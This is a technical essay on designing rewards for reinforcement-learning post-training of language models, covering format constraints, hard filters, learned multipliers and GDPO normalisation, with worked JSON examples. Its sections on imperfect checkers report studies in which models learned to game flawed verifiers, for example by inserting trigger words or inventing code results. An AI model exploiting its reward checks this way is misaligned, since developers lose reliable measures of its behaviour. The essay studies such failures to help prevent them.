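In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) derive how GRPO advantages change when a task reward $R$ is multiplied by a factor $S$ that is larger for shorter responses. The difference between a response's reward and the group's mean reward then contains the term $R\,(S-\bar{S})$, where $\bar{S}$ is the group's mean $S$. They assume that $R$ lies between 0 and 1, so brevity matters little in a poor response and more in a good one. If $R$ is negative, the same term makes brevity a disadvantage.

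### Two repairs

One repair is to set an explicit floor, a fixed reward that every violation gets. A product with a yes-or-no constraint already sets this floor at zero. Adding 5 to every preference score before multiplying is equivalent to leaving the scores of compliant responses unchanged and giving every violation −5, because the two rewards differ only by a constant. In the example, this floor produces 93% A, 1% B and 6% C. It also prevents a high preference score from compensating for a violation. The rare violation with a preference score of 10, which cut compliance from 95% to 78% under the weighted sum, would also get −5.

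The floor's effect still depends on the zero point of the preference scores. If the scores drop by 3 and the floor stays at −5, compliance falls from 99% to 86%. The developer therefore has to either fix the zero point first, for example by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt, or set the floor a fixed distance below the lowest score of any compliant response in each group.

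A fixed floor for invalid responses can also exceed the reward of some valid ones, as in *Video-FLAIR*. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) gives malformed or abandoned answers −0.25, so a valid answer whose reward was otherwise zero would score below them if its repetition penalty reached 0.3.

The other fix is to rescale preference scores so that they are always positive. In their chat experiments, Li and colleagues used $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, the probability of beating a reference response, which is also where Wang and colleagues start. This value has no offset and always lies between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues cite training stability as their reason, but the rescaling also removes the sign problem.

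Rescaling compresses the rewards, so the KL penalty has to change too. If the reference score is 0, A gets 0.73, B gets 0 and C gets 0.27. With $\beta$ still at 1, the policy produces A 33% of the time, B 56% and C 11%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it produces A more than 99% of the time. Li and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001 in chat training. Their length factor has its own strength setting, which was 0.33 for mathematics and 0.00133 for chat, although they present the product as removing the trade-off weight that a sum needs.

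### Which reward depends on the other

A developer can count quality only when the format is valid, or pay a format bonus only when quality passes a threshold. With a bonus of 5 and a quality threshold of 0, the two rules are

$$R_1 = c\,(r+5), \qquad R_2 = r + 5\,c\cdot\mathbb{1}[r \ge 0]$$

| Rule | A: complete JSON | B: wrapped JSON | C: empty object |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$: quality counts only if the format is valid | 93% | 1% | 6% |
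| $R_2$: format bonus only if quality passes | 94% | 6% | under 0.1% |

$R_1$ protects the format because a response that violates it gets 0, however good the content is. But it also encourages responses that are valid and nearly worthless. The empty object earns 4 points and a complete one earns 6, but an attempt at the complete object earns 0 if it breaks the syntax. If fewer than two-thirds of such attempts are valid, the empty object has the higher expected reward. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) adds a judge model that scores the content and ignores the formatting, in order to catch generic filler that passes the paper's JSON checks.

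$R_2$ protects quality because the empty object gets no bonus, so the policy almost never produces it. But the wrapped JSON keeps its full preference score, so a high enough score can again make up for a violation. For example, a violation with a score of 10 would beat the complete JSON's total of 6. The threshold also has to suit the prompt. If it were 1.5 instead of 0, the complete JSON would miss the bonus and the policy would go back to wrapping its output 90% of the time.

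*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recommends making the easier reward depend on the harder one, arguing that a model often optimises the easier reward whatever the weights. In its experiments, this conditioning improved the prioritised objective more than a larger weight did. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes from the gradient of the reward that, when a well-formatted wrong answer earns more than a badly formatted one, training on hard problems pulls the model towards good formatting, because the model rarely produces a correct answer to reinforce.

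Format is usually the easier requirement, so this advice favours $R_2$. It assumes that a good answer in the wrong format still has some value. If the output goes to software that crashes on any extra text, such an answer has no value, and $R_1$ is the better choice. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team used a related rule that switched between a safety score and a helpfulness score.

The condition can also be gradual. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, describes replacing a plain sum of rewards with a smooth gate. The gate weights side rewards in proportion to $f\,\sigma(f)$, where correctness $f$ runs from 0 to 1. This factor is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when $f = 0.5$ and 0.73 for a fully correct answer. Because the side rewards include penalties for cost and redundancy, the gate also removes those penalties from wrong answers, so a wasteful wrong answer scores the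 same as an efficient one.

### The hard filter as a restricted policy

Lower the floor for violations without limit, and their factor in the optimal-policy formula shrinks to zero. What remains is

$$\pi_{\text{filter}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_c(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\mathbb{1}[c(x,y)=1]$$

where $Z_c(x)$ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, A keeps its weight of 0.54 and C its weight of 0.04, giving 94% and 6%. This is also the limit of the weighted sum as its constraint weight grows.

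Without a preference score, the filter keeps the reference policy's proportions, 67% A and 33% C. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes this as the distribution closest to the reference policy in KL divergence among those that always pass the check. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on a yes-or-no reward converges to it as $\beta$ goes to zero. With no KL penalty at all, a policy that always gave the same valid answer, such as an empty JSON object, would score as well as a varied one.

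Before that limit, rejected responses keep some probability. In the example, a reward of 1 for passing raises compliance from 30% to 54% at $\beta = 1$ and to 96% at $\beta = 0.25$. These figures follow from the odds formula for the weighted sum, which *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) also derives for this case. When there is also a preference score, lowering $\beta$ differs from lowering the floor because a smaller $\beta$ also magnifies differences in preference, which moves the policy towards A alone rather than the 94–6 split.

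### Penalising, discarding and resampling

Developers use "filter" for at least three procedures. A reward floor keeps responses that violate a constraint in the training group and gives them a low score. Sample filtering removes those responses before the update. Rejection at inference does not change training, but draws new responses until one passes the checker.

Under GRPO, a very low floor almost removes the effect of quality on the advantages of compliant responses. In the earlier group of one A, two Bs and one C, a floor of −5 gives advantages of +1.35 for A, −0.96 for each B and +0.58 for C, so the update encourages the empty object. With a floor of −100, A gets +1.02 and C gets +0.98, because the gap between compliant and non-compliant responses dominates the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Training then resembles training on compliance alone until the model produces groups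 in which every response complies.

If the developer discards both Bs before computing advantages, A gets +1 and C gets −1. The quality signal is clear, but no update directly penalizes wrapping. B becomes rarer only if the updates to other responses happen to lower its probability. A developer can instead fine-tune the model to imitate the retained samples. If those samples come from the reference policy, the model would learn the 67–33 mixture, unless the developer also selects them by preference score.

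Rejecting noncompliant responses at inference can produce the same distribution as the ideal hard filter. In the example, a model trained only on preference complies 10% of the time, and 94% of its compliant responses are A and 6% are C. Rejection therefore takes about ten samples per answer, and with a limit of 20 attempts, about 12% of requests would still fail. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, mention another option, constrained decoding, which blocks any next piece of text that would break the required structure. They caution that it can lower output quality, particularly for complex structures.

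For abstention, a lower floor isn't always better. Suppose a correct answer has a preference score of 2 and "I don't know" has −1, and the developer treats wrong answers as violations with reward $m$. Ignoring the KL penalty, a model with confidence $p$ in its answer does better by answering if

$$p > \frac{-1-m}{2-m}$$

With the plain product, $m$ is 0 and the right-hand side is negative, so the model should always guess. With a floor of −5, it should guess only above 57% confidence, and with a floor of −50, only above 94%. As the floor goes to −∞, the model should abstain unless it is certain. For JSON, the model can usually avoid a violation by writing different text, but for a factual question it may not know which answer would be a violation.

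### When every response fails

If all the responses in a group violate the requirement, they all get the floor reward, and the group produces no signal. For a compliance rate $p$ and $G$ independent samples, this happens with probability $(1-p)^G$. At 30% compliance and eight samples, it affects 6% of groups. At 1% compliance, it affects 92%, and doubling the group to 16 samples only lowers this to 85%.

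When every response in a group violates the constraint, a weighted sum would still provide a training signal because the preference scores differ, but the model would learn to write responses that score higher on preference and still violate the constraint. A hard filter provides no signal for these groups, which is less harmful but leaves the model without training on the prompts where it most needs it.

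Partial credit gives some of these groups a signal. Lu and colleagues trained a small open model, LLaMA-3.2 3B, to write JSON that follows a schema, a formal description of the required fields and types. The schemas were long and deeply nested, so rewarding only fully valid output gave a sparse signal. They instead rewarded the proportion of correct tokens (small pieces of text). After 10,000 samples, the model scored 35.59% on their schema benchmark, compared with 31.15% under the all-or-nothing reward and 28.51% before training. Asking the model to write reasoning comments inside the JSON helped more, raising the score under the all-or-nothing reward to 44.89%.

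*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a coarser scale, giving 1 for complete JSON, 0.5 for valid JSON with missing or mistyped fields, and 0 for anything else. When the rewards are multiplied, partial credit can again let a high preference reward compensate for a constraint failure. If the wrapped JSON in the example scored 0.5, its product would be $0.5\times2 = 1$, the same as for the complete JSON.

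Supervised training before reinforcement learning can raise $p$ instead. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) uses one pass over worked examples to make structurally correct outputs more likely. By the formula above, raising compliance from 1% to 30% would cut the share of silent groups of eight from 92% to 6%. But this training needs good examples, and Lu and colleagues could not generate enough valid JSON for their most complex schemas. They also found that a model sometimes struggled with basic syntax even after supervised training.

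A curriculum introduces requirements in stages. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* turns auxiliary rewards on in sequence, later turns them off, and ends with a phase that uses only the main reward. *RL-Struct* (2025) trained a model on several partial JSON rewards at once, without a schedule, and still observed a learning process resembling a curriculum. Removing the reward for valid syntax sharply reduced valid output, so the other partial rewards did not make up for it.

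Thresholds also make the reward sensitive to small changes in a judge's score. If the threshold is 0.8 and the judge's score for the same response varies between 0.78 and 0.82, that response can gain or lose its entire preference reward. Li and colleagues applied a length penalty only when the preference score was above a threshold. Every threshold they tried did worse than GRPO without a penalty, and they blame the abrupt change at the threshold.

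### A checker error that training finds

A hard filter relies entirely on its checker. If the checker rejects a compliant response (a false negative), that response loses all credit for quality. If the checker accepts a response that violates the constraint (a false positive), that response is treated the same as a compliant one.

Suppose a bug makes the JSON parser ignore any text before a code block. It then accepts a fourth response, D, which is a long explanation followed by the JSON in a code block. D makes up one in a thousand reference responses, taken from B's share, and has a preference score of 4 because the reward model favours thorough explanations. Before training, the checker accepts only 0.14% of violations. Under the ideal hard filter, the results depend on the KL penalty:

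| $\beta$ | Compliance according to the checker | True compliance | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In training, this would happen gradually. With 512 responses per batch, D appears about once every two batches. In a group with one D, one A and two Bs, and a floor of −5, D gets an advantage of +1.35 and A gets only +0.58. Each appearance makes D more probable, so it appears more often and is reinforced more often. The compliance rate reported by the checker does not reveal this change.

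### Evidence on imperfect checkers

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors by training two small models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. With an accurate checker, the models improved from about 20% correct to 90%. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

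False positives did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50, and progress stalled. When it accepted any response containing "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off below normal. When the accepted word was "python", the model began writing code and inventing the results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

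The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer produced fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse final performance. For trigger phrases, the outcome depended more on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether responses containing it tended to score above or below average with a correct checker. Common phrases associated with worse responses caused collapse, while rare ones usually faded.

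The last result may not carry over to D, even though D is rare and always a violation, because the checker was the only reward in these experiments. When a preference reward model scores D above A, it supplies reinforcement that the rare phrases lacked. This is an inference from the formulas, and Egashira and colleagues did not test it.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, supports the broader finding that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and repeat them. In one study it cites, phrases that typically open a piece of reasoning could fool the judge, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, training against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, mostly into empty outputs. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46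 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical.

According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers, while model judges tend to accept wrong ones. A strict JSON parser should therefore be harder to exploit than a model that judges tone, though a parser that repairs many kinds of malformed output loses some of that advantage.

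The remedies for both kinds of error are partial. For false negatives, the same work has a small language model recheck some of the rule checker's rejections and uses its verdicts to correct the training signal. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain rule reward. For false positives, Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every tenth step largely prevented the stalls, but it had to be used every second step to prevent collapse. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

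Monitoring also becomes harder as training succeeds. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied a model that had to solve grade-school mathematics problems and put each answer in a box. They measured how often the format checker scored a fully successful response above a failed one, where 50% is chance. As correct formatting rose from 42% to 98% of responses, this measure fell from 92% to 51%, even though the checker still recognised unboxed answers with 99.5% accuracy. Nearly all the remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format, which a format checker does not penalise.

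A developer who thought the drop meant the checker was failing might retrain it on the model's latest outputs, which contain hardly any format violations. In a separate experiment on electrocardiogram data, this kind of retraining made a checker worse at detecting violations, so more of them got through. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each checker against violations of its own requirement and keeping examples of such violations in its training data.

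## Theory of a compliance target with a learned multiplier

A developer who uses a weighted sum chooses a weight and learns the compliance rate afterwards. With constrained optimisation, the developer sets the target rate $d$ and training finds the weight, by solving

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c]\ \ge\ d$$

The averages run over prompts and responses. When $c$ is 1 or 0, its average is the compliance rate, which is why *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* uses only yes-or-no costs. A target is harder to state for a constraint model trained on comparisons, because its scores have an arbitrary offset. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead require the trained policy's average score to exceed the reference policy's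 by a set margin, so that the offset cancels.

### The Lagrangian and its dual

The Lagrangian adds the constraint to the objective, with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d\big)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $-\lambda d$ is a constant, so the best policy is the optimal policy of the weighted sum $r+\lambda c$. Substituting that policy back in leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone, called the dual function:

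$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r+\lambda c)/\beta}\Big] - \lambda d$$

Huang and colleagues derive this formula and show that $D$ is convex. Its slope is the compliance rate at $\lambda$ minus the target, so $D$ is smallest where the two are equal, or at $\lambda=0$ if preference training alone exceeds the target. The update $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda+\eta(d-\hat c))$ is gradient descent on $D$.

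In the JSON example, suppose the target is 95%, the step size $\eta$ is 5, $\beta=1$, and training fully adapts the policy to each multiplier value before moving to the next.

| Round | Multiplier | Compliance rate | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.1% | +4.25 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 88.7% | +0.32 |
| 3 | 4.56 | 91.5% | +0.18 |
| 4 | 4.74 | 92.8% | +0.11 |
| 5 | 4.85 | 93.5% | +0.08 |
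| 11 | 5.08 | 94.8% | +0.01 |

The multiplier approaches 5.13, the weight that the odds formula gives for 95%.

### A target in place of an exchange rate

By the argument from the theory of the weighted sum, the policy at that multiplier has the highest preference score, after subtracting the KL penalty, of any policy with at least 95% compliance. It therefore solves the constrained problem.

A fixed weight can produce any policy that a learned multiplier can. With a learned multiplier, the developer specifies a compliance target instead of a weight, which matters when the scores change. If a new reward model doubled every preference score in the example, a fixed weight of 5.13 would give 87% compliance. With a 95% target, the multiplier would rise to 6.19 and compliance would stay at 95%.

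Training still trades preference score for compliance, even though the developer no longer sets the rate directly. At the optimum, the multiplier $\lambda$ is the rate at which the preference score, after the KL penalty, falls as the compliance target rises. Raising the target from 95% to 96% lowers that score by about 0.05 points. A developer can monitor $\lambda$ to see whether the trade-off is getting worse.

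The dual function depends only on the reference policy and the two scores, so Huang and colleagues propose finding the multiplier before training. They score a stored set of responses from the reference policy, minimise $D$ numerically, and then train once with the resulting multiplier. In one illustration they used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The estimate can miss rare responses that matter after training. For example, the violation with a preference score of 10, which appears once in a thousand samples, would be absent from 128 responses to its prompt 88% of the time. The calculation would then give a multiplier of 5.13, and the ideal policy would comply 78% of the time.

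### What an average allows

A shared multiplier, like a fixed weight, can reach a target on average while compliance is very low on one kind of prompt. Suppose that 95% of prompts are like the JSON example, and 5% ask for a deeply nested schema on which preference training alone would leave compliance at 0.01%. A shared multiplier of 7.23 meets the 95% target, with 99.4% compliance on the ordinary prompts and 12% on the nested ones. This is the optimum because complying lowers the preference score much less on the ordinary prompts.

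Graded costs allow a further kind of compensation, in which a very safe response offsets an unsafe one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, where costs above 0 are unsafe. One response has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5, so the average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of 0 although the second response is unsafe. In the paper's experiments, a model whose average cost was already below the limit still gave unsafe responses to nearly half the prompts, and further training under the average limit did not make it safer. A yes-or-no score prevents this, since no response can score better than compliant.

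When a model can abstain, a limit on its average rate of wrong answers can be what the developer wants. Suppose that an answer gets a preference score of 2 whether or not it is right, "I don't know" gets −1, and the developer limits wrong answers to 5% of all questions. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on wrong answers and no KL penalty, the model gets a higher expected reward by answering when its confidence exceeds $1-3/\lambda$. If its confidence is accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the limit leads to a multiplier of about 9.5 and a threshold of about 68%. The threshold is the same for every question because the multiplier is, and the developer didn't have to choose it.

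### Stricter constraints

The most direct way to fix uneven compliance is to set a separate target for each prompt type. The theory allows this because it covers several constraints, each with its own multiplier. In the example above, the multiplier would settle at 5.13 for ordinary prompts and about 12.2 for nested ones, with 95% compliance on both. However, the developer has to know the types in advance, and a type's average can still mask poor compliance on some of its prompts.

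Peng and colleagues apply the requirement to every response. They penalise only the part of each cost above the limit, so a very safe response cannot offset an unsafe one. An ordinary multiplier relies on Slater's condition, which says that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. A ban on all violations leaves no room, so they use a penalty weight that only rises, up to a cap. For a yes-or-no check, their rule amounts to a compliance target of 100%, and the policy moves towards the hard filter.

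They used the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B to compare the stricter rule, which constrains every response, with Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that limits the average cost. According to the cost model used in training, the share of safe responses rose from 44% to 91% with Safe RLHF and to 96% with the stricter rule. GPT-4, which had no part in training, judged 51% of responses safe with Safe RLHF and 72% with the stricter rule. The stricter rule did better under both judges, but some of its responses still violated the constraint.

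A model's measured average cost may also satisfy the limit by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train against a pessimistic limit, requiring the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the threshold. They then test the finished model on held-out prompts and return it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the threshold. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found". To certify a 95% compliance rate with 95% confidence, a similar test on 1,000 held-out JSON prompts would require about 961 compliant responses.

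The guarantee limits the chance of returning a model whose true average cost is too high. It does not limit the cost on individual prompts, and it assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, no returned model was unsafe. However, zero failures in 30 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of almost 10%, and because every candidate passed the test, the trials do not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

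Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. They aim for first-order stochastic dominance, which means the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any quantile. Extra weight on the upper quantiles focuses the constraint on rare, severe failures.

The constraint used in training is weaker than dominance, because it adds up improvements only at the quantiles where the new policy has a lower cost. Suppose half the reference responses have a cost of 1 and half have a cost of 5, and training changes these to −3 and 6. The measured improvement is 2, even though the worse half has become worse. The paper acknowledges that the measure does not by itself certify dominance. Dominance adds nothing for a JSON parser, because its score is yes-or-no and the compliance rate determines the whole distribution. A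 developer could instead apply dominance to each prompt's failure rate, which would expose the failures on nested schemas.

### Infeasible targets and runaway multipliers

If no reachable policy meets the target, the multiplier keeps rising. Suppose the reference policy cannot produce valid JSON on 10% of prompts. Average compliance then cannot exceed 90%, and a 95% target adds at least $0.05\,\eta$ to the multiplier every round. The rising multiplier has no effect on the impossible prompts, but it pushes the policy towards the hard filter on the others.

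A feasible target can cause a similar problem if the model learns the behaviour slowly. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which predates these uses in language models, warns that the multiplier can become very large in the meantime and cause huge policy updates. It proposes normalising the weights on the main reward and all the constraints so that they add up to 1. This limits the size of the combined reward while still allowing a constraint to dominate it.

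Normalising the weights requires care when there is a KL penalty. In the JSON example with $\beta=1$, a constraint weight of 1 gives only 54% compliance even without a preference score. To reach 95%, the developer would have to lower $\beta$ to about 0.26 or less, or scale it together with the other weights.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed-weight penalty on the amount by which the average misses its limit. In the JSON example, any weight above 5.13 would give the same ideal policy, so the developer needs only a weight that is large enough. However, the penalty switches off abruptly once the limit is met, and the constraint still applies to an average.

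GRPO creates a separate problem because it divides the combined reward by its standard deviation. In a group of one A, two Bs and one C, doubling the multiplier from 5.13 to 10.26 lowers the weight on the standardised preference score from 0.71 to 0.29 and the weight on the standardised constraint score from 1.49 to 1.22. The larger multiplier therefore mainly weakens the preference signal. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* combines advantages instead of rewards so that the denominator no longer depends on the multipliers, although, as the paper acknowledges, this does not exactly preserve the original constrained objective.

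### Delay, oscillation and noise

In the table of rounds, the policy adapts completely before each change in the multiplier, but in real training both change in small steps. Suppose the log-odds of compliance start at the reference policy's value and move only a tenth of the way towards their ideal value each round. The multiplier keeps rising while the policy lags behind, and it peaks at 14.8. It then falls slowly, because compliance can exceed a 95% target by only 5 points but can miss it by up to 95. After about 40 more rounds the multiplier passes 5.13 and keeps falling to 3.4, and compliance dips to about 90%. These swings get smaller over time, but a developer who stopped training at that point would get a model that misses the target.

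A smaller step size reduces these swings and the effect of noise in the measured compliance rate, but it slows the start of training. With 512 independent responses at 95% compliance, the measured rate has a standard error of about one percentage point. If 26 of them belong to a rare prompt type with its own target, the standard error for that type is more than four points. Averaging over several batches gives a steadier estimate but adds delay.

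Larger batches do not correct a checker's bias. If the checker catches 70% of violations and raises no false alarms, a measured compliance rate of 95% corresponds to a true rate of about 93%.

### Convergence of the last policy

Standard guarantees for alternating updates apply to the average of all the policies visited in training, but developers deploy the last one. Averaging the parameters of a large network does not average its behaviour. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with a game in which one player tries to increase a product $xAy$ and the other tries to decrease it. Each plain update rotates the pair $(x, y)$ around the solution and moves it slightly farther away, so the pair never converges. The KL penalty dampens this rotation on the policy's side, but the Lagrangian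 remains linear in the multiplier.

The optimistic method first predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses those predictions to make the update. In the experiments, the multiplier's update uses $2g_t-g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the current gradient and $g_{t-1}$ is the previous one. If the shortfall from the target has just dropped from 20 points to 10, this expression equals $2 \times 10 - 20 = 0$, so the multiplier stops rising while compliance is still 10 points below the target.

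The main theorem covers policies that can assign any probability to any response, with exact updates. It makes three assumptions:

- Some policy exceeds every target by a fixed margin.
- All rewards are bounded.
- The reference policy gives every response at least some probability $p_{\min}>0$.

With suitable step sizes, an upper bound on the distance from the latest policy and multiplier to the solution then shrinks by a constant factor each round.

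For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy approaches a neighbourhood of the solution. This result also requires that the network can represent a policy that exceeds the targets, that small parameter changes cause small changes in log-probabilities, and that each update has a bounded error. The size of the neighbourhood depends on that error and on $p_{\min}$, which cannot exceed one divided by the number of possible responses. With 100,000 tokens to choose from and responses of 100 tokens, that upper limit is $10^{-500}$, so the theorem gives little idea of how close a real model would get. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves bounds for a related method but leaves parameterised policies to future work, because they can make the problem non-convex.

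Li, Ju and Shroff ran their experiment with a common clipped update instead of the one in the theorem, and chose step sizes to make plain training unstable. The optimistic method met the safety constraint, and plain training did worse. This supports the claim about stability, but a developer could instead have kept plain training and used smaller steps. Moskovitz and colleagues apply learned multipliers to composite preference rewards, aiming to prevent over-optimisation.

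### Calibration without retraining

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use the multiplier to choose among its responses. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) notes that solving for the multiplier step by step while generating text would take too much computation. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues find it once in advance in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). They sample several responses to each of a small set of prompts, score them, and estimate the slope of the dual function. Average cost never rises as the multiplier increases, so a binary search can find the value that meets the limit. They cap the search range because the best multiplier may otherwise be infinite.

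They prove that the estimate improves with more prompts and more responses per prompt, but the constants in the bound grow exponentially with the size of the rewards divided by $\beta$. For the JSON example with a cap of 10, the bound becomes informative only with more than $10^{40}$ responses per prompt, so developers cannot use it to choose a sample size.

The calibrated score can then rank complete responses in best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and returns the highest-scoring one. They present the multiplier as exact for this use and as a heuristic for methods that steer each token. Even for best-of-$N$, compliance only approximately matches the target. In the JSON example, with a multiplier of 5.13, every compliant response scores above the wrapped JSON, so best-of-8 fails only when all eight samples are wrapped. This gives 94% compliance, which is close to the target. With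 the same multiplier, best-of-4 gives 76%.

In tests on two 3-billion-parameter models, multipliers smaller than the calibrated one led to responses that exceeded the cost limit, while larger ones met the limit but made responses less helpful. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness on the model reported in detail. Calibration avoids retraining and makes the target easy to change, but it can only select from what the existing model produces.

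## Experiments with format and length rewards scored by rules

In the theory so far, weights apply to rewards, but in a GRPO run they apply to advantages, which GRPO computes by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The effective weights in the update can therefore differ a lot from the weights set in the training script. Several teams have tested ways to correct this, mostly with format, length and correctness rewards that a program computes.

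### Nominal and effective weights

Let $z_{r,i}$ be the preference score of response $i$ after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation $s_r$, and let $z_{c,i}$ be the same for the constraint score, with standard deviation $s_c$. If the total reward is $w_r r + w_c c$ and its standard deviation is $s_R$, the GRPO advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{w_r\, s_r}{s_R}\, z_{r,i} + \frac{w_c\, s_c}{s_R}\, z_{c,i}$$

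Each reward contributes in proportion to its weight times its standard deviation within the group. Take the JSON group of one complete object (A), two wrapped ones (B) and one empty one (C), and set both weights to 1. The preference scores have a standard deviation of 1.22 and the compliance scores 0.5, so preference counts 2.4 times as much as compliance. The total is 2 for A and each B, and 0 for C, so A and B get the same advantage of +0.58 and C gets −1.73.

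The spread of a yes-or-no reward also changes during training. At a compliance rate $p$ it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at 50% compliance, 0.22 at 95% and 0.10 at 99%. A fixed weight on format therefore has less effect as the model learns the format.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between one reward and the advantage in very large groups:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(c, A) = \frac{s_c^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(c, r)}{s_R\, s_c}$$

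This is their result for two rewards with weights of 1. If the rewards are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the correlation is $s_c/s_R$, so the reward with the larger spread has more influence. If they conflict, the covariance is negative and can outweigh the first term, which makes the correlation negative. In the JSON group the formula gives −0.58, so the compliant responses have a lower average advantage than the non-compliant ones, even though the developer put a positive weight on compliance.

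### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, from Liu and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA, changes the order of the operations. For each prompt, it first standardises every reward on its own within the group. It then multiplies these separate advantages by the developer's weights and adds them:

$$S_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{R_{k,i} - \bar{R}_k}{s_k}$$

Finally, it subtracts the mean of $S$ over the whole training batch and divides by the standard deviation. This keeps the size of the updates stable when a developer adds more rewards. Some of the team's runs without this step failed to converge. Ichihara and colleagues had proposed the same separate normalisation a few months earlier, without the batch step.

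The example that motivates GDPO has two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, so a response's total is 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without the standard deviation | GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |

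Any two unequal numbers become the same pair once they are standardised, so GRPO cannot distinguish a response that meets both requirements from one that meets a single requirement. GDPO gives the first case twice the advantage. (The figures use the standard deviation that divides by $n-1$. The other examples here divide by $n$, which would turn 0.71 into 1.)

But with only two responses, the better one gets the positive advantage under every method. The example is about how much weight one prompt gets relative to others in the batch. Removing the standard deviation also separates the first two rows, but Liu and colleagues calculate that GDPO keeps many more distinct advantage values as the number of responses or rewards grows.

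The three-response example from Liu and colleagues is less convincing. Two responses meet only the first requirement and the third meets only the second, so every total reward is 1 and GRPO produces no signal. With equal weights, GDPO produces no signal either, because each response's two advantages cancel when added. They write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, which is true of each reward separately but not of the sum.

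Having more distinct advantage values is not always better, either. Suppose that in a group of four responses, one meets only the format requirement, two are correct but badly formatted, and the last fails both. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage of +0.58. GDPO gives +0.73 to the well-formatted response and +0.42 to each correct one, because valid format is rarer in this group. A developer who cares equally about format and correctness may not want the well-formatted response ranked above the correct ones.

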